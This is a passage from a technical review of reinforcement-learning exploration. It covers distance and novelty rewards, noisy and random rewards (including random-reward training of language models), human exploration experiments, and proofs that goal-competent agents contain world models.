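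When the goal's position is unknown from the start, the same reward is less effective. Hutsebaut-Buysse, De Schepper and colleagues (2022), in *Structured Exploration Through Instruction Enhancement for Object Navigation*, had an agent search for an object, such as a red box, in a simulated house with seven rooms. The reward was again the reduction in shortest-path distance minus 0.01, with a bonus of 10 for success. After 5 million steps, a standard agent found the object in about 35% of episodes when it was the only object in the house, and in about 20% when there were others. When the instructions also named the next room on the shortest route, the agent succeeded almost every time.

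The agent could walk to an object but couldn't work out where to look for it. The reward for entering a room depends on where the object is, which the agent doesn't know, so to the agent the reward is partly noise. However, the agent trained for only 5 million steps, a five-hundredth of the training in DD-PPO, so the experiment doesn't show that the reward would fail with more training.

### Novelty bonuses that fade too early

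An agent that doesn't know where its target is has to explore, and a novelty bonus may encourage this better than a distance reward. For the house, Hutsebaut-Buysse and colleagues suggest training the part of the agent that chooses rooms with a reward of 0.1 for each room it hasn't yet visited in the current episode and −0.01 otherwise. But a bonus that depends on what the agent currently observes can disappear while much of the environment is still unexplored.

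*Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a corridor of alternating blue and white tiles, where the agent sees only the tile it stands on. At the far end there are several blue tiles in a row. An RND agent's bonus soon falls to zero for both colours, so the agent gets no bonus for finding this unusual pattern, because each tile in it looks like any other blue tile.

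Their method, RC-GVF, keeps RND's fixed random network, whose output for an observation we can call z. But its predictors have memory and must predict the discounted sum of present and future values,

z_t + γz_{t+1} + γ²z_{t+2} + …

Suppose z is 1 for blue and 0 for white, and γ = 0.6. On a blue tile in the alternating part, the discounted sum is 1 + 0.36 + 0.13 + …, or about 1.56. At the start of a long blue stretch, it is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, or 2.5. A predictor that still outputs 1.56 there is wrong by 0.94, and the bonus returns. With γ = 0, only the current tile counts, so the target is the same as in RND.

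Predictions further into the future are also more affected by randomness, as with the noisy TV. RC-GVF therefore trains several predictors and multiplies their error by how much they disagree. Once they agree, the bonus vanishes even if the outcome remains random.

Ramesh and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated lock with 100 columns. In each column, one of ten actions leads to the next column and the other nine lead to a dead end, so random actions would succeed with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The agent receives only a noisy observation of its state. Each correct action gives a reward of −0.01, and the agent receives a reward of 10 at the end. After 20 million frames, RC-GVF had reached the last column in all ten runs, while RND had reached column 46 on average and never got past column 58.

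RC-GVF was also tested in the partially observed grid worlds of MiniGrid. Existing novelty methods there often scale their bonus by how many times the agent has visited each state in the current episode. This count comes from the simulator and, like the distance in DD-PPO, isn't available to the agent. When no method had these counts, RC-GVF did significantly better than the earlier methods. When the agent could see in all directions, RC-GVF was competitive even with methods that used the counts.

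A longer prediction still doesn't solve the problem of the sign in the corridor. The agent sees both versions of the sign within a few episodes, and its predictors eventually all assign them equal probability. RND and RC-GVF then both stop rewarding the agent for looking at the sign. The distance under the agent's belief still falls by one step on average every time the agent reads the sign, because the target's position is unknown again at the start of each episode.

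## Learning when the external reward is missing, noisy or unrelated

Suppose the agent in the walled grid pursues its goal while also receiving a random reward at every step, unrelated to its position or action. How its episodes end determines whether it can average out these random rewards over time.

### What a random reward does to the return

Let the random reward have mean m and standard deviation σ. If every episode lasts exactly T steps, the reward's expected contribution to the discounted return is

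m(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = m(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

The policy doesn't appear in this formula. The random reward adds the same amount to every policy's expected return, so it can't change which policy is best.

Adding a random reward at each step makes the best policy harder to find. Suppose episodes last 50 steps, reaching the goal gives a single reward of 1, there is no discounting, and the random reward has a standard deviation of σ = 5. The total random reward per episode then has a standard deviation of 5·√50, or about 35. If one policy succeeds in 75% of episodes and another in 25%, the gap between their average returns reaches two standard errors after about 6 episodes with each policy when the goal reward is used alone, but only after about 40,000 when the random reward is added.

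If reaching the goal ends the episode, the mean matters as well. Suppose the agent starts nine steps from the goal, pays a cost of 1 for every step, and runs out of time after 50 steps. These are its expected totals, including the random reward:

| Mean of the random reward | Walking to the goal | Staying away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | −50 |
| +0.5 | −4.5 | −25 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1.5 | +4.5 | +25 |

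With a mean of +0.5, the agent still does best by walking to the goal. With a mean of +1.5, each extra step increases the agent's total reward on average, so the best policy is to stay away from the goal. Agents with a positive reward for closeness hover next to their goal for the same reason.

A 0/1 reward for reaching the goal is much more fragile. With a mean of m, walking to the goal yields 1 + 9m and staying away yields 50m, so a mean of only 0.025 makes staying away better. A negative mean makes any quick end to the episode attractive, including a jump into lava.

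One remedy is to keep all episodes the same length. If the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal, and only the step penalty stops, the random reward contributes 50m whether or not the agent gets there, so the agent should walk to the goal. Another remedy is to subtract the average extrinsic reward, but if that reward is a meaningful −1 per step, subtracting its average removes the agent's reason to hurry. The agent can't tell from the reward values alone whether a constant reward is a meaningful penalty.

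### Weighting, separating or ignoring the extrinsic reward

An agent with the combined reward α·r_ext + β·r_int can reduce the noise by lowering α. In the example with 50-step episodes, a weight of 0.01 on the random reward reduces the number of episodes from 40,000 to about 10. The same weight would also shrink any useful extrinsic reward by a factor of 100.

*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that designers usually set the balance between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards by hand and keep it fixed, although the right balance may differ between tasks, stages of training and even states. Too much weight on the intrinsic reward can also do harm. In *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025), RND and two similar bonuses could slow learning in an environment where the extrinsic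 reward was already frequent and useful.

The agent can also keep separate value estimates for the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, Q_ext and Q_int, and choose actions by α·Q_ext + β·Q_int. Noise in the extrinsic reward does not affect Q_int, and the agent can change the weights without relearning from scratch. Its choices will still be erratic if it gives a noisy Q_ext a large weight.

Setting α to 0 protects the agent from an unrelated reward but also removes any useful one. Ideally, the agent would work out whether its reward is useful, for instance by testing whether the state and action help to predict it. But a reward that looks unrelated may depend on something the agent can't observe. The test would also have failed in the nine-room maze, where an agent without an intrinsic reward never reached the goal, so a constant prediction of 0 would have fitted all of its data.

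### Experiments with randomised rewards

No published experiment appears to have randomised the extrinsic reward of an agent that also rewards itself for approaching a goal. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning with language models, where a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in such rewards.

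Suppose the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ⁻. The expected reward is ρ⁺ for a wrong answer and 1 − ρ⁻ for a correct one, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

A common training method compares several answers to the same question and subtracts their average reward, so all that matters is J, the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the checker flips 40% of its verdicts at random, J is 0.2, and correct answers still earn more reward on average, but only slightly. At 50%, J is 0 and the reward is unrelated to correctness.

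In an experiment included in the survey, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% without flips. With 50% flipped, it didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4. So the formula gives the direction of learning but doesn't guarantee stable training.

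Several groups have seen scores rise after training on random rewards, although with J = 0 we would expect a model to drift aimlessly. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two versions of the model OLMo-2 on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One version was from the end of the model's main training and the other from slightly later. They did this with answers from each version, in 16 runs apiece.

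| Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, earlier version's answers | Average gain, later version's answers | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | +2.9 points | 14% |
| Later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | +13.7 points | 80% |

Their explanation is that random updates sometimes strengthen a skill the model already has but rarely uses. The best runs overstate the effect because picking them out requires the correct answers, but the average gains don't have this problem. In a further test that supports the explanation, a slightly later version trained on random tokens instead of questions. Its accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the instruction to solve a maths problem remained in place, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% without it.

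Other researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such gains in Qwen models to memorised test answers and reports no meaningful improvement on newly generated arithmetic. Memorised answers can't fully explain the results of Mao and colleagues, who also used newly generated problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews a dispute about clipping, which limits the size of each update and may favour answers the model was already likely to give. If it does, training on a random reward would consistently push the model towards those answers as well as adding variance.

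These gains give little reason to expect that a random reward would help an untrained agent in a maze, because the agent has no latent skill for random updates to strengthen.

### An agent that never sees the reward

In *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) hid the extrinsic reward from the agent with a *wrapper*, a layer of code around an ordinary environment. The wrapper adds a goal to each observation and checks after every step whether the agent has reached it. In grid worlds the observation has to match the goal exactly, and in continuous environments it has to be close enough. The distance only determines success, so the agent gets no reward for getting closer. It learns with hindsight relabelling and DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network.

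The agent chose its own goals by one of three rules. Uniform selection picks any point in the space of possible observations, even if the agent can't reach it. Novelty selection divides this space into cells and gives each cell the weight

1/(p + 0.01)^n,

where p is the share of all steps the agent has spent there. With n = 1, a cell the agent has never visited has a weight of 100, and one where it has spent a tenth of its time has a weight of about 9. Intermediate-success selection uses

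1/(|q − q*| + 0.01)^n,

where q is the agent's success rate for goals in the cell and q* is a target rate. If q* is 0.5, a goal the agent reaches half the time has a weight of 100, and one it reaches 90% of the time has a weight of 2.4. This rule also tries cells that the agent has visited but never aimed for. The novelty and intermediate-success rules both include some uniform choices, so that the agent doesn't get stuck on a few goals.

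The comparison agent used DQN with the environment's own reward and no goals. In Cliff Walking, a grid of 48 cells, it received −1 per step and −100 for falling off a cliff, which also sends the agent back to the start. Over eight runs per method, the goal-seeking agents reached the best policy slightly sooner than the comparison agent, whichever rule they used. They fell more often at first because they never received the penalty, but they still learned to avoid the edge because falling greatly delayed reaching the goal. They would have had no reason to avoid it if the cliff had been a shortcut.

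Frozen Lake is a slippery grid where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise goes to one side. Falling into a hole ends the episode. The goal-seeking agents took two to three times as long as the comparison agent to reach a similar, stable reward. No agent reached the best possible average of about 0.7, and each method was run only four times. The intermediate-success rule did worst because it kept choosing risky goals whose success rate is close to the target rate even under the best policy. Hindsight relabelling may also have hurt performance, since it gives too much weight to lucky outcomes, but Åström and colleagues did not test this.

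The hardest environment was a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up speed. Reaching the top of the lower hill gives a reward of 10, reaching the top of the higher one gives 500, and either ends the episode. To gain enough speed for the high hill, the car has to come close to the top of the low one. The comparison agent reached the high hill in two of eight runs, and in one of those two it learned to do so more consistently. The goal-seeking agents reached it sooner but only intermittently. They had an advantage in the tests because they were given the high hill as their goal, while the comparison agent had to discover the 500-point reward.

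Part of the difficulty was that each goal specified both a position and a speed, such as the top of the high hill at a standstill, although the task allowed any speed. Åström and colleagues are therefore extending the method to goals that cover a range of values.

In both the ice and valley environments, average success over many goals improved during training, but success on individual goals rose and fell sharply. Nothing in the valley is random, so the researchers suspect that the agent forgot some goals while it practised others. Someone who needs one particular skill may therefore have to choose carefully when to stop training.

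All three environments are small and fully observed, and the comparison agent had no novelty bonus. The rewards that the wrapper hid were informative, so the experiment doesn't directly test how the agents cope with noisy or unrelated ones. However, replacing the rewards with random numbers would not affect the goal-seeking agents, which never receive them, while the comparison agent would lose its only guidance.

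### Rewarding what the agent can still learn

A novelty bonus doesn't need the extrinsic reward either, but it can keep rewarding the agent for observing noise. One remedy is to reward the agent when its predictions improve instead of when they are wrong. *Curiosity-Critic* traces both ideas to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed a reward for prediction error in 1991 and a reward for improvement later that year.

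*Learning progress monitoring*, or LPM, the method that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduced, is a recent version. The agent trains a world model that predicts the next observation and, after each step, takes the logarithm of the model's squared error. A second network, g, learns to predict what this number would have been before the model's latest update. The reward is

r_int = g(o,a) − log(current error),

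where o is the observation and a the action. If an update halves the error from 0.4 to 0.2, the reward is log 0.4 − log 0.2, or 0.69. In front of a TV showing static, the error is about as large after the update as before, so the reward averages zero.

The network g predicts an average error because a single comparison can be misleading. The old model may have predicted one outcome correctly by luck, which would make the reward negative even though the model had improved overall. Assuming the noise is normally distributed, the researchers prove that the reward is zero only when the model has learned nothing.

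They tested LPM in a version of Mountain Car with an extra action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the space of positions and speeds each agent visited, averaged over five runs. "Model disagreement" rewards an agent for reaching situations where several world models make different predictions. "Controllable features" rewards prediction errors only for features that help infer the agent's actions.

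| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 77% | 67% |
| Model disagreement | 91% | 61% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| Controllable features | 91% | 13% |

Noise hurt LPM the least, although its lead over model disagreement is smaller than the spread between its own runs. Without noise, LPM explored less than two of the other methods did. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, it reached an average of 1,348 across one version without noise and two with noise, about 8% more than the next best method.

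The researchers also gave several Atari games extra idle actions that replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM's score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders*, while a method that had done better without noise lost its entire score. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 40 to 50 million.

None of the agents in these experiments had a goal. LPM directs the agent to whatever it can still learn about, which is useful if the target could be anywhere. But the reward disappears once the model stops improving, and it never favours the target over any other unfamiliar place.

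### Distance from where the agent has been

So far we have used temporal distance to measure how far the agent is from its goal. An agent can also use it to measure novelty, by working out how far it is from the places it has already visited. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, give the agent the reward

b(s_t) = min d(s_k,s_t),

where the minimum is over all earlier states s_k in the same episode and d is the successor distance, learned by contrastive matching. Their method is called ETD. Returning to a place earns nothing, because its distance from itself is 0.

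The successor distance d that ETD uses reflects failed attempts as well as the number of steps. With γ = 0.99, a step that succeeds only a tenth of the time counts as 9.6 steps, so ETD gives larger rewards for places that the agent rarely manages to enter. If d were the shortest distance instead, every new cell in a grid would earn 1, because the agent has just come from a neighboring cell, and the bonus would work like a simple visit count.

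Jiang and colleagues tested ETD in MiniGrid. In the hardest maze, it came close to the best possible result within 20 million training steps, half as many as the strongest earlier method, NovelD. They then added random noise to every observation in a task with a key and a door. This made every observation different, so NovelD, which counts visits within an episode, failed completely. ETD still did well because two noisy views of the same place are only a few steps apart.

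However, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* found that ETD favored random events. When one starting image always led to the same next image and another led to a random one, ETD kept giving a higher reward for the random one. In the Mountain Car test above, its coverage fell from 82% without noise to 54% with noise.

The definition of distance may explain the difference. Suppose a TV shows one of 50 pictures at random at every step. An agent trying to reach a particular picture may have to wait a long time, so with γ = 0.99 each picture is about 41 steps from any other, which makes a new picture a distant state. Whether the agent seeks it out depends on whether its network distinguishes the pictures or ignores their differences, as it apparently did when the noise was everywhere.

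Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, use contrastive matching without calculating a distance in steps. Their method, C-TeC, uses the same kind of lists as the single-goal agent, φ(s,a) for the current state and action and ψ(s_f) for a later state in the same episode. The reward is the difference between the two,

r_int = ‖φ(s,a) − ψ(s_f)‖.

Training makes the lists similar when the later state is easy to predict, so the agent earns more when its future is hard to predict. With a perfect network, the average reward would be

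E[log p(s_f) − log p(s_f|s,a)],

where p(s_f) is the state's share of all the later states in the agent's memory and p(s_f|s,a) is the chance of finding the agent there after this action. Three actions illustrate the formula:

| Where the action leads | Share of memory, each place | Chance after the action, each place | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four familiar places | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.22 |
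| Always the same familiar place | 0.20 | 1 | −1.61 |
| One of four rarely visited places | 0.01 | 0.25 | −3.22 |

The formula gives more reward for familiar places that are hard to predict from the current state and the least for rarely visited places, which is the reverse of an ordinary novelty bonus. The agent still explores because it finds new places on the way, and these then become familiar. In practice, networks also make larger errors in unfamiliar places, which raises the reward there.

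Mohamed and colleagues illustrate the difference between C-TeC and ETD with a choice between two branches. In one, the agent moves forward at every step, and in the other it gets stuck 90% of the time. ETD favors the sticky branch because its states are far apart in time. C-TeC favors the fast branch, which soon takes the agent to places it has often been.

Without any extrinsic reward, C-TeC visited more positions than RND and two other methods in an ant maze, a humanoid maze and a task with a robot arm. In the ant maze it covered about 1,100 positions after 30 million steps, 1,900 after 50 million and 2,500 after 500 million. The humanoid learned to escape its maze by jumping over the wall. C-TeC did about as well as ETD with the ant, better with the humanoid and worse with the arm. It did much better than ETD in Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers food and makes tools.

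C-TeC also explored all of a 256×256 grid that contained a noisy-TV region. Noise that changes at every step doesn't help the network match a state with its future, so the lists tend to leave it out. As in the single-goal experiments, replacing the two lists with one combined network ruined exploration.

An agent could use one learned temporal distance both to seek novelty and to reach a goal. It would maximise its distance from past states until it knows of a target, then minimise its distance to that target. Mohamed and colleagues leave combining their bonus with a task reward to future work.

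### How people explore without guidance

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested people on a version of the noisy TV problem in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. The 57 participants moved through a network of 61 images by clicking one of three disks below each image. Three images were goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and there were no other rewards. Participants had to find a goal five times. At one point on the route, a disk led to a random image from a set of 50. From there, one disk always led back to the route and the other two led to another random image.

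In practice, everyone could reach only one of the goals, which was worth 2 francs for some participants and 3 or 4 for others. Those who had found the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep looking for a better one, and they spent the most time among the random images. Their searches didn't get shorter from the second round to the fifth. Some participants with the 4-franc goal also kept returning to the random images, although they knew there was nothing better to find. Getting lost doesn't fully explain this, because 30 of the 57 participants reproduced the whole route when asked afterwards to draw a map.

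The researchers then fitted reinforcement learning models to the clicks. Each model kept separate value estimates for money and for an intrinsic reward, and combined them with weights that depended on how much more the participant could hope to win. The model that rewarded novelty, meaning rarely seen images, fitted better than those that rewarded information gain or surprise, or had no intrinsic reward. The novelty model predicted just over 40% of clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. Modirshanechi and colleagues caution that a model with about 30 parameters summarises behaviour and may not describe how people think.

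*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) had found a role for learning progress in an earlier experiment. In it, 55 students played a guessing game with no reward for correct answers. Three cartoon characters hid behind a hedge, each following a different pattern, and the students guessed where the character they had chosen would reappear. They could switch characters at any time. The researchers used a learning model to estimate how much each student's predictions were improving.

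Students were more likely to stay with a character while their predictions improved. A one-standard-deviation increase in learning progress reduced the odds of switching by about 12%, while novelty had no clear effect on that decision. When students chose the next character, a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected learning progress, though the influence of novelty declined over time. By contrast, a 2014 study by Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb found that people's own reports of their progress did not predict which game they chose next.

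The two experiments differ in ways that may explain their results. The students had three characters to choose from, so novelty soon wore off. Participants in the later study had 50 random images and could nearly always find one they had rarely seen. The later study also involved money, and its participants were searching for something specific. Neither team tested a model in which getting closer to a goal is rewarding, although most participants who were looking for money had learned how to reach one.

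## What reaching goals teaches about the environment's dynamics

An agent can become very good at reaching one goal while learning little about how its environment works. Suppose the walled grid has a slippery floor and the goal is always column 4, row 1. The agent only needs to know which way to move from each of the other 24 cells, such as down in column 3 and right at the gap. The best moves are the same whether a step succeeds with probability 0.8 or 0.3, because slipping slows every route by the same factor. The agent doesn't need to know this probability, and we couldn't work it out from the agent's choices.

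With more goals, the best choices can start to depend on how likely each move is to succeed. Suppose the agent can reach one goal by a slippery route of 5 cells or a dry route of 8. If each step on the slippery floor succeeds with probability p, the slippery route takes 5/p steps on average, so it is quicker when p is above 0.625. For another goal, the slippery route is 5 cells and the dry route is 6, so the slippery route is quicker only when p is above 0.83. If the agent correctly takes the slippery route to the first goal and the dry route to the second, p must lie between 0.625 and 0.83. Each further goal can narrow the range. An agent that picks the quickest route to every goal therefore has information about p, even if it never stores p as a number.

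Temporal distances contain this information more directly. In the earlier teleporter example, the agent landed either 1 or 20 steps from the goal, and the teleporter itself was 19.1 steps from it. These three distances determine the probability of landing near the goal. One of the 19.1 steps is the teleport, so the average distance after landing is 18.1 and the probability is (20 − 18.1)/(20 − 1) = 0.1. Each goal gives one such equation, so an action with five possible outcomes needs at least four goals. Exact distances to enough goals usually determine all the transition probabilities. Learned distances are less reliable, particularly those learned by regression on time gaps, which ignores failed attempts.

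### Recovering a probability from the agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have a model of its environment. The proof is a procedure that recovers the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour doesn't require an agent to have one.

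The environment has a finite number of states, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then immediately turning on the dishwasher, and the number of subgoals is its *depth*, n. A goal can also include alternatives, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them.

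The agent's *failure rate*, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best policy. If the best policy achieves a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

Suppose we want to know how often a step down from a particular cell succeeds. We give the agent a goal with two alternatives:

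- start with a step down, then go to the cell and attempt the step ten times, with at most k successes;
- start with a step right, then do the same, with more than k successes.

The agent can't influence how many attempts succeed. It can only pick the more likely alternative, and its first step shows which one it has picked. We then repeat the question with different values of k. If the true probability is 0.8, the chances are:

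| k | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at most k successes | 12% | 32% | 62% | 89% |
| Chance of more than k successes | 88% | 68% | 38% | 11% |
| Best first step | right | right | down | down |

The best agent switches at k = 8, so we estimate the probability as 8/10 = 0.8. If the true probability were 0.3, the agent would switch at k = 3.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose wrongly at k = 8, because 38% is more than half of 62%. It can't choose wrongly at k = 7 or k = 9, where the gap is too large, so it switches at 8 or 9, and our estimate is 0.8 or 0.9.

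### The error bound

The first step counts as one subgoal and each attempt as two, so ten attempts require a depth of 21. For an agent that is competent up to depth n, with n above 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.1 at n = 51, which allows 25 attempts, and 0.05 at n = 201, which allows 100. For a perfect agent, the bound equals the standard error we would get by making the same number of attempts and counting the successes. But the agent chooses its first step before it makes any attempts, so the information must already be in its policy.

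A less competent agent can compensate for its failures by being competent at deeper goals. With δ = 0.75, the bound is twice as large as for a perfect agent, and goals about four times as deep offset the increase. For any δ below 1, a large enough n makes the error as small as we like. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

The bound is weaker for rare events. If P = 0.01, a perfect agent at n = 201 has a bound of about 0.01, as large as the probability itself. An agent that is highly competent by this standard can therefore still treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible. The bound is zero if an outcome is certain or impossible.

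The theorem guarantees nothing at n = 1, where the very next state has to satisfy the goal. Richens and colleagues show that no procedure can recover even a rough range for P from the policy of an agent that pursues only such immediate outcomes. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the outcome, but not how likely it is. It would choose the same action whether two actions' chances of success were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.02 and 0.01. Its choices would even be optimal in an environment where all actions had identical effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects were.

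When an agent always takes the step that leaves the shortest estimated distance to the goal, that estimate already accounts for the rest of the route. The result for immediate outcomes therefore doesn't apply to this agent, even though it may look equally short-sighted.

### The recovery experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. The agents learned a world model from 500 to 10,000 random steps and then used it to plan for whatever goal they received. The researchers trained ten agents for each amount of experience.

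The recovery procedure used only the agents' choices, and the agents chose between simpler alternatives than those in the proof. Suppose each step has a 0.2 probability of slipping, and the agent can choose between a single slip and m successful steps in a row. The probability of seven successes is 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21, and the probability of eight is 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17. The agent therefore prefers the run of successes when m is 7 or less and the slip when m is 8 or more. Switching at this point is correct only if the slip probability is between about 0.188 and 0.204.

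The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Random steps in training | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Increasing the goals' depth beyond 100 hardly helped, probably because most of the remaining error was in the agents' own models. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action an average of 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes over 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned.

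The procedure also worked where the theorem guarantees nothing. At every depth, the agents failed so badly at some goals that their worst-case failure rate was 1, but their average failure rate was much lower, which was enough for the procedure to work. However, all these agents already had an explicit world model, learned from random movement. The experiment therefore shows that we can extract a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't show that training an agent to reach goals produces one.

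### Agents that randomise or can't see the full state

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose their actions partly at random. The failure rate then has to be below ½, because otherwise an agent could meet the condition by tossing a fair coin between the two alternatives. One of the two always happens, so this agent succeeds half the time, which is at least half the best possible chance. Its failure rate is therefore at most ½, but its choices contain no information about P.

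For N attempts, which require a depth of 2N + 1, the new bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

With P = 0.5 and 100 attempts, this bound is 0.073 for δ = 0 and 0.117 for δ = 0.4. The original theorem gives 0.05 and 0.065 for agents that don't randomise. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√N, but L grows without limit as δ approaches ½.

Cifuentes then proves that the same bound holds under partial observability, even in an environment where every state looks the same. An agent in such an environment never knows where it is, but the either-or goals don't require it to. After its first step, the agent can move at random, and it will eventually be in the right cell and attempt the step. The number of successes has the same distribution as if the agent had gone there on purpose. Only the first choice is difficult, because it depends on P.

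The result relies on defining goals by the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If we instead define goals by what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, the agent can achieve its goals perfectly without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if agents had to be quick, since moving at random would no longer be the best strategy. Most of the distance rewards in earlier sections favour speed, so the result may not apply to agents trained with them.

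A further extension reduces the range of goals an agent must be good at. With ten attempts, the original either-or goal covers all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes shows that goals with just two sequences are enough, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, much like those in the recovery experiment. For agents that don't randomise, the error then shrinks in proportion to (log N)/N. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts divides (log N)/N by 50 but 1/√N by only 10. The proof covers perfect agents and, with goals about three times as deep, agents with a failure rate below ½.

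### Competence and training

Both papers assume an already competent agent and work out what its policy must contain. Neither explains how the agent became competent, or whether a distance reward would make it competent. An agent trained to reach single states never practises choosing between "at most eight successes" and "more than eight".

Reaching single states is also a much weaker requirement. If every state is reachable from every other and there is no time limit, an agent that moves at random eventually reaches any state with probability 1, so its failure rate for these goals is 0 even though it knows nothing about the environment. An agent that has to be quick needs to compare routes, as in the slippery corridors, but how much this reveals depends on the routes and goals it encounters.

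Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem shows only that a policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses this information to plan. We have to examine an agent trained with a distance reward to find out what it has learned.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* did this for point-goal navigation. The agent had the usual position sensor but no camera or touch sensor, and it was again rewarded mainly for progress along the shortest path. Neither the training nor the network was designed to produce a map.

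After about 2 billion steps of training, the agent reached 95.1% of its targets in buildings it had never visited, with an SPL of 0.63. A simple rule of walking straight towards the target and following the wall around any obstacle had an SPL of only 0.46, even with advance information about which way round was better.

Without memory, the agent almost never succeeded, and its performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, over which the agent travelled 89 metres on average. A simple classifier could also tell with 98% accuracy, from the 3,072 numbers in the memory, whether the last action had ended in a collision. Ten of those numbers were enough for 96%. The agent had no collision sensor, so it must have learned to compare its actual movement with the movement it should have made.

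To test whether the memory contained a map, the researchers let the first agent reach its target, then copied its memory into a second agent, the probe, which travelled from the same start to the same target. The probe had trained separately for this task and did not affect what the first agent stored. The probe's SPL was 0.85, compared with 0.63 for the first agent.

However, this comparison exaggerates the value of the memory, partly because the test left out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent had failed. A fairer comparison is with two control probes, one that started with an empty memory and one that received the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same path. The trained agent's memory raised SPL by 0.13 over both.

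The probe skipped many of the first agent's detours and sometimes crossed floor that the first agent had never touched. In a sample of 216 episodes, 62% of the first agent's paths included at least one detour that formed a rough loop, and these detours averaged about 8 metres. The probe did equally well when it had to travel from the target back to the start, so the memory was more than a list of moves to repeat. With its position sensor switched off, a probe could still complete many trips of up to 5 metres from memory alone.

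In another test, the researchers trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory, covering everything within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by dividing the area where it overlapped with the real one by the total area the two covered. The average was 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% with an untrained agent's. When the agent had walked along one wall, the network often drew a parallel wall on the other side, as in a corridor. The agent had never touched the second wall, so this part of the plan must have come from what the networks had learned about buildings in general.

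A floor plan is nearly a world model in this task, because the simulated robot moves without error and so the position of the walls determines whether a step forward succeeds. But the agent's map was selective. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the agent's past positions from its memory, their errors were larger for positions on detours. The agent had apparently kept what it needed to reach the target and forgotten much of the rest.

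Results for an agent with a depth camera were inconclusive. Floor plans drawn from its memory scored slightly lower on overlap than those from an untrained network (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on a measure that gives equal weight to free and blocked space (61.8% against 53.1%). The researchers suggest that an agent that can see has less need for a detailed map.

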